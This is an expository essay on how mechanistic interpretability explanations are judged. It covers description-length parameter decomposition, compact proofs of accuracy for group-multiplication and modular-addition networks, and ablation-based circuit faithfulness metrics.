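A short description of a network's activations may not be a short description of how the network computes them. Since 2025, several researchers have tried to compress the parameters instead. The idea, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains it, is that training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them.

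Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's parameters as one long vector and split it into a sum of components. They reject the neuron-by-neuron description as accurate but unnecessarily long. A good decomposition, in their view, has components that add up to the original parameters, needs few of them on any one input, and keeps each one simple. They measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix reads activations along one direction and writes along another, and a matrix of higher rank is a sum of several of these. If there are C components in total, each one in use on a given input costs

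log₂ C + α × (its rank) bits,

where log₂ C pays for naming the component and α is the cost per unit of rank.

The number of mechanisms depends on α. If α is 0, the shortest description treats the entire network as one component. If α is very large, every component has rank one. For values in between, suppose there are 1,024 components, and two rank-one components are active equally often. If each is active in half of the cases where the other is, merging them shortens the description only if α is below 5. If the overlap is 90 per cent, the threshold rises to 45. Description length therefore determines how finely to divide a network only after someone has chosen α.

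A false explanation can also score well on compression. One could invent a separate small network for each task and add a leftover component so that all the components sum to the original network. Each input would then need only one component, but none of the components would reflect how the original network works. Braun and colleagues exclude this by requiring the output to stay the same when they remove any combination of the unused components, fully or partly. In effect, they need a test based on interventions because compression alone doesn't rule out such explanations.

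Their method recovered known mechanisms in three toy networks, but each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. They trained a function to predict how much each subcomponent matters on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, they multiplied each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and required the output to stay close to the original. A subcomponent with g = 0 could therefore be anywhere between off and fully on. They also penalized high values of g so that as few subcomponents as possible would be treated as important. The new method worked on harder toy networks.

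*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Two of the training objective's five terms require the output to stay about the same when unimportant subcomponents are changed, one with random changes and the other with changes an adversary chooses to do the most damage. Another term keeps the number of important subcomponents small, and another keeps the sum of all subcomponents close to the original weights.

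The remaining term penalises frequent use, because one rank-one subcomponent can still contain two unrelated mechanisms. A subcomponent that matters on 100 tokens incurs a penalty proportional to 100 × log₂ 101, or 666. For two subcomponents that matter on 50 tokens each, the corresponding total is 567, so separating the mechanisms lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that errors in a frequently used subcomponent do more harm, so describing it requires more precision and therefore more bits.

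The method had 38,912 subcomponents available and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered on any one token. Some subcomponents span several of the units that researchers usually study. For example, one pair directs attention to recent tokens in several attention heads, and removing the interaction between the two destroyed this behaviour in all the heads that had it. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single subcomponent.

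The decomposition did not split features as its capacity grew. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available rose from half to four times the original, whereas transcoders used nearly all their directions at both sizes tested. This is good evidence that the number in use reflects something about the model and not just the size of the dictionary.

The short description has a considerable error. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Transcoders trained in the usual way did worse with the same number of active parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to match the final output instead, some did better than the decomposition, raising the loss by about 0.23 compared with the decomposition's 0.42.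 But those transcoders raised it by around 3 when their inputs contained errors from earlier layers. The decomposition's error hardly changed between tests, as one would expect if it were using parts of the original computation.

The adversary exposes a more serious weakness. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, it had moved the model's output distribution by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and after 160 steps by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In superposition, inactive circuits add small amounts of noise that normally cancel out, and an adversary can switch off the circuits whose noise cancels the rest. They suggest requiring robustness to the changes people would want to make, but don't have a definite threshold.

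They also doubt that they are compressing the right thing. A short list of the parameters used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, since it leaves out how the subcomponents interact at the nonlinearities. No general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity exists yet. The subcomponents were also not clearly easier to interpret than ordinary transcoder directions. When a language model had to pick out the one text on which a subcomponent or transcoder direction was inactive, it did about as well with both.

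### The cost of wiring, parts and meaning

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) addresses this gap between short descriptions and understandable ones. It represents a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box computes something and the wires carry the results. The same network can have many diagrams. An explanation assigns a meaning to each box, and these meanings must combine along the wires into a correct account of what the whole network does.

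Gauderis and colleagues interpret the two terms of minimum description length as the complexity of an explanation E, written L(E), and its faithfulness, measured by the length of the corrections needed to make E match the network. In statistics, noise in the data makes it reasonable to add the two together. But researchers have the network's exact weights, so Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a limit on the error and then looking for the least complex explanation within it. This prevents brevity from making up for errors that the explanation's users cannot accept.

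People's vocabularies differ, so nobody can measure the complexity of an explanation directly. Gauderis and colleagues therefore give an upper bound with two parts:

complexity ≤ representation cost + interpretation cost.

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and each kind of box. A box that appears many times has to be described only once. The ten-input network could therefore consist of one kind of box, the absolute value, with a copy on each input and an addition at the end. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to connect what the boxes compute to concepts people have. This is small for the absolute value, since most readers already know the concept.

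Redrawing the diagram without changing what the network computes can lower the representation cost. Under the paper's parsimony criterion, the new diagram improves the explanation only if this reduction is at least as large as any increase in the interpretation cost. For example, a new diagram that takes 500 fewer bits to describe its wiring and boxes is a worse explanation if people need 700 more bits to understand the new boxes. This could happen if the redrawing replaced boxes that match familiar concepts with fewer, less familiar ones.

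Only the representation cost is easy to compute. Gauderis and colleagues describe the interpretation cost as subjective and offer no direct way to measure it. They prove that if the code for diagrams gives shorter lengths to those that are easier to interpret, every compression improves the explanation by their measure. But choosing such a code requires knowing which diagrams are easier to interpret. They suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical structure, because they conjecture that an intelligent system's most important behaviour is mostly understandable to people. If the conjecture is false for some network, the diagram with the shortest code may not be the easiest to interpret.

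### Short in which language?

The main objection to compression as a criterion is that an explanation's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the single letter R stands for the whole region table of the ten-input network, and no explanation in that language would be shorter.

A result from the 1960s, the invariance theorem of Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, limits how much the language matters. Let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that produce x in two general-purpose programming languages, U and V. Then

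K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program in U that can run programs written in V. This constant is the same for every x, so it becomes unimportant as the descriptions get longer. But an interpretability researcher usually has one network and two explanations, and c may be larger than the difference between them. In the ten-input network with arbitrary scales, the shortest programs for the table and the list differed by a few hundred bits, which the choice of programming language could easily reverse.

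The constant matters less when a saving recurs on every input. The autoencoder for GPT-2 saves almost 4,000 bits per token over the raw activations, though some of that comes from discarding detail. Over a billion tokens, no plausible translation program would be long enough to cancel the saving. So we can use description length to establish that the activations have a great deal of structure, even where we can't use it to choose between two close accounts of it.

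The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point about induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined an object as "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds that nobody examines before that date. The grue hypothesis seems more complicated to us because the definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need to mention the date to define "green". An interpretability researcher could similarly invent a word for "shows a dog if the picture is in the test set, and a cat if it isn't". In a language with that word, a hypothesis about the strange feature is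 as short as one about dogs, and it fits the test results equally well.

Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have already used in successful predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of conciseness allows something similar, since it measures length relative to a background theory. This works among researchers who share a vocabulary, but it counts against an explanation that needs a new concept, even if the network uses that concept.

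With networks, unlike emeralds, we can require researchers to define every new term in the network's own operations, and count the bits in the definition. In the absolute-value network, the new coordinate s shortened the output from "h₁ + h₂" to "s", but the saving disappears once we include the definition s = h₁ + h₂. The strange dog feature would need a definition that distinguishes test pictures from all others, and unless the network's weights can make that distinction, the definition has to list the pictures. Counting definitions rules out the most artificial languages, though it also favours descriptions that stay close to the weights. Compact proofs tie the measure to the network differently, by counting the computation needed to verify a claim about the network's performance.

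Another response is to choose the code openly. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls the simple two-part method "crude" and says that practical applications need refined versions, which it bases on universal codes. Such codes compress data nearly as well as the best explanation in a given class, whichever one that is. They make the choice of code less arbitrary within the class, but someone still has to choose the class. Gauderis and colleagues accept this and treat the code as a statement of which structures a researcher hopes to find. They argue that if the hope is mistaken, the description will be longer than necessary but not false.

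The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a reason not to insist on a single best framework. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Certain groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they move across the grid. Someone who follows the gliders can predict the grid with far less work than someone who updates every cell, but will make occasional errors when another shape gets in a glider's way.

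Dennett also allows for two observers who find different patterns in the same data. One may accept more errors in return for a simpler pattern, and they may disagree about what is pattern and what is noise. If both predict well enough for their purposes, Dennett sees no further fact that makes one of them right. This suggests that units and regions could both be real patterns in the same network, and that which to use depends on what someone wants to predict and how much error they can accept. It doesn't solve Goodman's problem, since "grue" compresses the evidence so far just as well as "green" does.

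## Proofs of performance as a criterion: two rival accounts of group multiplication

An explanation of a network should make it easier to prove that the network performs well. Anyone can establish a small network's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee a similar accuracy with less computation. This criterion judges an explanation by how much computation it saves, rather than by its length in bits, as description length does. Researchers have applied it to a dispute between two research teams over how the same kind of network performs group multiplication.

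### Multiplying matrices or checking cosets

The task is to combine permutations. A permutation of five objects moves each to a different one of five places, and there are 120 ways to do this. Applying a permutation y and then a permutation x gives another permutation, xy. For example, if y moves object 1 to place 3, and x moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then xy moves object 1 to place 5. The 120 permutations form a group, S₅, under this operation, which mathematicians call multiplication.

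The network receives x and y, gives each of the 120 permutations a score, and answers with the one that scores highest. It has a single hidden layer, with 128 neurons in these experiments. Neuron i adds a number lᵢ(x), which depends only on x, to a number rᵢ(y), which depends only on y, and applies a ReLU. The score of a candidate answer z is

f(z | x, y) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)),

where uᵢ(z) is the weight from neuron i to z, and b(z) is a bias. After training on a sample of the 14,400 possible pairs, such networks get nearly all of them right, so they have learned more than a list of examples.

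Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. One can assign each permutation a matrix so that the matrix for xy is the product of the matrices for x and y. Mathematicians call this a representation, or an irreducible representation if it doesn't split into smaller ones. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, uses its ReLUs to multiply them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate z. The trace of the final matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is largest when z = xy. Chughtai and colleagues found that each neuron's weights were combinations of the entries of one irreducible representation, and that the network's scores correlated with the traces.

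Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded instead that the network checks which cosets the product belongs to. The 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, since combining any two of them gives another. Combining each of the 24 with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 5. There are 25 sets of this kind, one for each pairing of object and place, and knowing which of them contain a permutation is enough to identify it.

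A neuron can check one of these sets by comparing the place to which y moves object 1 with the place from which x fills place 5. The product xy moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when these two places are the same. In an example from Stander and colleagues, l(x) is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on the second place, and r(y) is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on the first, so they cancel if the places match. If the neuron is on, the product doesn't move object 1 to place 5. If it is off, the sum may be zero or negative, so the network needs other neurons, such as one with the signs reversed, to tell these cases apart.

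The two accounts make very similar predictions about the scores. If the matrices are the 5 × 5 tables of zeros and ones that rearrange five objects, the trace counts the objects that z and xy move to the same place. The same number of the 25 sets contain both z and xy. The irreducible version of this representation has four dimensions, and its trace is always one lower. The correlation between scores and traces therefore supports both accounts.

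The two accounts differ on whether the hidden layer multiplies two matrices or checks whether two numbers cancel. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the "matrix" is +1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. They also found that neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4 per cent. The correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, even though these neurons often shared a representation.

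### From an explanation to a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a way to score such explanations. Someone writes a program, called a verifier, that reads a network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can lower it but not invalidate it. The explanation is scored on how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy and how long the program takes to run. A program that always returns 0 per cent is fast but useless, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding.

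For the permutation networks, the verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates a lower limit on this network's margin, which is the gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. If the lower limit is larger than the most these differences could take away from the margin, the real network must answer that input correctly. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test.

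Suppose the idealised network scores the right answer 10 points above any other. If each of the real network's scores is within 3 points of the idealised network's score, the right answer could lose 3 and a wrong one gain 3, which still leaves a lead of 4. If the scores could differ by 6, the lead might disappear, so the verifier has to count the input as a failure even if the real network gets it right.

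Gross and colleagues first tried the idea on 151 small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The transformers attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Running them on all 16.8 million sequences took about 2⁴⁷ operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. A proof that checked only sequences with at most three different numbers took about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation took around 2²¹ operations, but the best one they tabulate guaranteed only about 70 per cent.

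Part of the loss arose because the shorter proofs replaced a matrix that controls attention with a simpler approximation that has only one direction of variation. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be better for networks whose real matrix was closer to this approximation. This is some evidence that the bound measures how faithful an explanation is and not only how ingenious the proof is.

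### How the accounts scored

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 networks on S₅ and applied the method. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were almost perfectly accurate. The coset account gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. Wu and colleagues report no separate score for the matrix account, which leaves the ReLU step as a black box. Their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4 per cent accuracy on average. The guarantee was near 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 for most of the others. It averaged 91.7 per cent on the 55 per cent of networks that Wu and colleagues found, on inspection, to fit their account.

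In the simplest version of their account, the network assigns a number to each of the five places, a₁ to a₅. It has 25 neurons, one for each place i and object j. If y moves object j to place p, and x fills place i from place q, the neuron computes

ReLU(a_q − a_p).

When the neuron is on, it lowers the score of every answer that moves j to i, relative to the other answers. It never lowers the score of the right answer, xy, because if xy moves j to i, then p and q are the same place and the neuron is off. Every wrong answer loses some score as long as the five numbers are all different.

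The amount by which a wrong answer trails the right one depends only on how the two answers differ, not on x and y. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the closest wrong answer trails by 2 for all 14,400 pairs, so the verifier can find the idealised network's margin by running it on a single input. Bounding the idealised network's distance from the real one takes longer, but less time than running the real network on every input. For a group with n elements and a network with m neurons, the whole calculation takes time proportional to mn², compared with mn³ for brute force.

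This account explains both teams' findings. In the four-dimensional representation, the matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, and each neuron's weights come from one or two of these vectors. The weights are therefore combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. They also depend on only one fact about each permutation, such as where it moves object j, which makes them constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that any set of weights with both properties has this form. The matrix account misidentified the operation, however, because no neuron multiplies matrices.

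The coset account was right about individual neurons but left out how they combine. It requires l(x) and r(y) to cancel when the product is in a certain coset, but doesn't specify how large their sum should be otherwise. If the sum were close to zero for many other products, the network would often fail. A proof that uses only the coset account must allow for this possibility, and for similar freedom in the output weights.

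The unified account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues. S₅ has two four-dimensional irreducible representations, and networks learn one much more often than the other. The less common one multiplies the matrices of odd permutations by −1, so it turns some of the five vectors into their opposites, and the smallest set it rearranges has ten members. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the more common representation needs 5² = 25 neurons and the less common one needs 10² = 100. Across all the representations, their ranking by how often networks learn them matches the size of these sets, not the number of dimensions. This is good evidence for the account, because the proofs did not use these frequencies.

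### Interventions that came out the same way

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by making some changes to their networks that should damage a coset mechanism and others that should leave it intact. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and zero alone, so the coset account cannot hold. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks in each case.

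| Change to the network | S₅, Stander and colleagues | Addition modulo 53, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

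Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also reduced the networks' loss in both groups, although Stander and colleagues had presented this reduction as a strange property that the coset account explained and the matrix account did not. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it, because networks with a different mechanism passed them too.

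### What a score is worth

A poor guarantee is also weak evidence against an explanation. The coset account scored 0 per cent even though most of its claims about the neurons are true. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof, a step that no formal rule governs. For example, the coset account leaves out the bias b(z), which was large in the trained networks, so they had to decide how to handle it. They trained new networks without a bias for this test, and the guarantee was still 0 per cent. A defender of the account could still try to write a better proof.

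A guarantee near the true accuracy, obtained much faster than by brute force, is better evidence because the verifier has checked the explanation against the real weights. But it is evidence only about the property that the proof covers. Wu and colleagues could not use the same explanation to get useful bounds on the networks' loss, which also depends on how confident the networks are. A proof about accuracy on ordinary inputs also cannot distinguish "adds" from "picks the larger" in the absolute-value network.

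The computing time also leaves out the work of finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues used an automated procedure to assign neurons to vectors, ran it several times for each network because one step was fragile, and kept the result with the best guarantee. The guarantee is still valid, but the threefold saving over brute force applies only to checking an existing explanation.

The method was useful for finding gaps. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor guarantees lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors or used different numbers a₁ to a₅ in different neurons. All of these networks had passed both earlier tests, since their weights were combinations of matrix entries and constant on cosets. On two other groups, the account failed to fit 48 per cent of networks for the permutations of four objects and 78 per cent for the even permutations of five.

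### Rival accounts of modular addition

Researchers have had a similar dispute about networks that learn modular addition. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer places numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that similar networks often use a different algorithm. To add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, the "pizza" algorithm takes the point halfway between them, which lies in the direction of 7, and doubles that angle to get 14, or 2 o'clock. It has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, because the halfway point is the centre, which has no direction.

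Both accounts left open how the ReLU neurons carry out their part. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied this step in pizza networks that add modulo 59. They found that each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles that students use to approximate the area under a curve. With k for the frequency at which the numbers wind around the circle, and c for a candidate answer, the neurons together approximate

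∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The result is largest when c is the right answer. Because mathematicians know how to limit the error of such an approximation, Yip and colleagues could derive non-trivial bounds on the layer's output from the weights, without running all 3,481 pairs. They also found that the networks use additional frequencies, twice the main ones, to compensate for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

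Since then, several groups have argued that the rival accounts describe the same thing. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the clock and pizza algorithms as versions of one abstract procedure. They compare it to finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each neuron responds to an "approximate coset", a set of answers that are close together at that neuron's frequency, and combining a few frequencies singles out the right answer.

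Approximate cosets exist even when the modulus is prime. This weakens the comparison with addition modulo 53, because networks trained on that task cannot use exact cosets but might use approximate ones. The interventions still could not distinguish between the two accounts.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally in practice. They examined trained networks from the original clock and pizza study and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both kinds of network, the inputs to these neurons lay on nearly the same two-dimensional disc, as the pizza account predicts. The earlier study may therefore have concluded that the networks used different algorithms because it looked at the wrong features.

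An abstract account of this kind covers more networks but leaves open details that a proof needs, which is why the coset account scored badly. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) supply more of this detail for networks with one hidden layer in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They found that neurons with the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel and the right answer wins something like a majority vote. Their experiments use ReLU, but most of their theory is about networks whose neurons square their inputs.

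*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) shows why a proof has to compare the idealised network with the real one. Some of its networks were trained with so many wrong labels that their accuracy was only 0.40 per cent, but idealised networks built from the phases of their weights reached 95.8 per cent. The paper takes this as evidence that the real networks already contained much of the right algorithm. However, someone who tested only the idealised networks would wrongly conclude that the real ones could add, whereas a valid verifier could never guarantee an accuracy above 0.40 per cent for the real networks.

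### Larger networks

The main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger networks is that small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the actual error in their product was small. But a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine, and that bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. If so, even an explanation that is right about everything important might not give a useful guarantee.

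Researchers have also had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. If εₗ is the largest possible error at layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ,

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference, and tₗ is a limit on the error that the layer adds. If every layer could double an error, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers. The paper obtains meaningful bounds for single MLP layers of small language models, but not for a whole model.

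Part of tₗ arises because several features can act on the same neuron, but the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered. In an ordinary crosscoder for a model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for about 30 per cent of total feature strength at a neuron. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this to 80 per cent, but also raised reconstruction error by about 20 per cent. Proofs can therefore guide the search for better features before they give useful guarantees, although the features then partly reflect what is easy to prove.

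*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a more limited approach, using existing verification software to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of inputs. This guarantees the circuit is faithful there, but doesn't test whether understanding it makes the model's performance easier to prove. For larger models, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of how errors typically combine. These estimates might scale better, but they wouldn't guarantee the network's accuracy.

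## Faithfulness metrics and the prediction of interventions

Useful proofs are not yet available for whole language models, so researchers mostly test explanations by intervening on the model and checking whether the result matches the explanation's prediction.

At x = 3, only the first unit of the absolute-value network, h₁, is on, and setting it to zero lowers the output from 3 to 0. The unit description and a table of hidden-layer regions both predict this, because both give the output as h₁ + h₂. A table of input regions gives an output of 3 regardless of the hidden units' values. The experiment is therefore evidence against defining regions over the inputs, but not against using regions in general.

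### Ways of removing a part

Researchers call removing part of a network "ablation". The rest of the network still takes input from that part, so they have to replace its output with another value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) review the options in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Zero ablation uses 0. Noise ablation uses the value the part takes when random noise corrupts the input. Mean ablation uses the part's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation, also called patching, uses its value on another input.

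These choices can lead to different results even in the absolute-value network. Suppose the inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, equally common, so h₁ averages 1.

| What replaces h₁ | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no ablation) | 3 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 |
| Its mean | 1 | 4 |
| Its value on a random input | 0, 0, 1 or 3 | 3, 3, 4 or 6 |

At x = −3, someone using zero ablation would conclude that h₁ doesn't matter, while someone using mean ablation would find that removing it makes the output too large.

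Miller and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that zero and noise ablation can push a model far from its normal activations. Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to normal, but they remove only the information that varies between inputs. If every sentence in a dataset ends just before a name, mean ablation preserves a component's signal that a name comes next, while zero ablation removes it.

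Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests claims about what a part of a network computes, as well as whether the part matters. If a claim is right, certain inputs should be interchangeable for that part. Researchers swap the part's values between such inputs, do the same for every other part the explanation covers, and check whether the network still performs well. For example, someone might claim that h₁ carries only the sign of x. The inputs 3 and 8 should then be interchangeable for h₁, but when h₁ takes its value from the input 8, the network outputs 8 on the input 3, so the claim is false. The full procedure is often impractical because it treats each path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

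### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

To score a circuit C, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's behaviour is left. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. The measure m is usually the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 4.2 for C, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8.

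The ratio can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the right answer. One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) had a faithfulness of 3.48, so its logit difference was more than three times the full model's.

Wang and colleagues, who in 2023 described a GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names, added two further requirements. Write F(C) for the average logit difference of C, and C∖K for what remains of C after removing the parts in K. A circuit is complete if

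|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts in C.

In other words, damaging the circuit and damaging the full model in the same way should have similar results. A circuit is minimal if, for every part v in it, there is some set K of its other parts for which

|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

In the earlier network, A and B both copy the input X, and the output is A OR B. If X is 1 and ablation sets a node to 0, the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, since it outputs 1 like the full network. But it isn't complete, because when A is ablated in both, the circuit outputs 0 and the network still outputs 1. The circuit {A, B} is complete, but B seems unnecessary as long as A is there. B still belongs under Wang and colleagues' definition, because removing it changes the circuit's output once A is gone.

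Many studies measure minimality more simply, as the share of the model's connections that the circuit contains. Bayat Makou and colleagues did so for their 75 circuits. {A} scores better than {A, B} on this measure, even though {A} fails the completeness criterion. The original definition avoids this conflict but takes a lot of computation to check. A circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers can test only a sample.

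### Parts that compensate for each other

In the two-node network, B does the same thing whether or not A is there, but parts of a language model can change their behavior when another part is removed. After researchers remove an attention head (one of the units that move information between tokens), later heads sometimes perform some of its function during the same run, without further training. This is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023, and Wang and colleagues saw similar backup heads in GPT-2.

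Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit difference and a later head adds 1, for a total of 5. When a researcher removes the first head, the later head raises its contribution to 3. The total therefore falls by only 2, half of what the first head contributed. Both numbers are correct, but 4 measures the head's contribution and 2 measures how much the model depended on it. A good explanation should predict both, which requires knowing how the later head responds.

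*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, whereas permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. In both birds and models, the result of an intervention depends on the part removed and on how the rest of the system responds. The paper therefore recommends predicting which downstream quantities should and shouldn't change, as well as the effect on the output. In the example above, measuring the second head before and after the removal would distinguish self-repair from a backup that was fully active all along.

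### How much the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues identified six choices that researchers make when they ablate a circuit, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which tokens. No two of seven earlier studies had made all the same choices. To see how much these choices matter, Miller and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit. The original study had used mean ablation on whole heads and found that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections, which matches how Wang and colleagues specified the circuit, the median score was well over 100 per cent. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit leaves out, lowered the score.

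The faithfulness score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after taking the ratio of circuit to full model. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or about 98 per cent. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average about 538. Wang and colleagues averaged first. On single prompts, some of their circuit's scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

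Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, for which the correct circuit should have been clear. In one of them, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, whereas resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out. An earlier study had graded three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms used or approximated resampling, and none had fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling circuit, and adapted two of them to ablate connections, all three scored perfectly. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined without a choice of ablation method and metric.

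MIB deals with this by fixing the choices. For each prompt it supplies another prompt to patch from, and it scores circuits of many sizes. If C_k is a circuit with a share k of the model's connections, the benchmark's two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. A high CPR means that a method finds parts that help the model give the right answer. A CMD near 0 means that its circuits behave like the model, including where the model does badly.

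On GPT-2's name task, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. A fast search method that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients scored 0.03 when the search used patching and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because the benchmark also uses patching.

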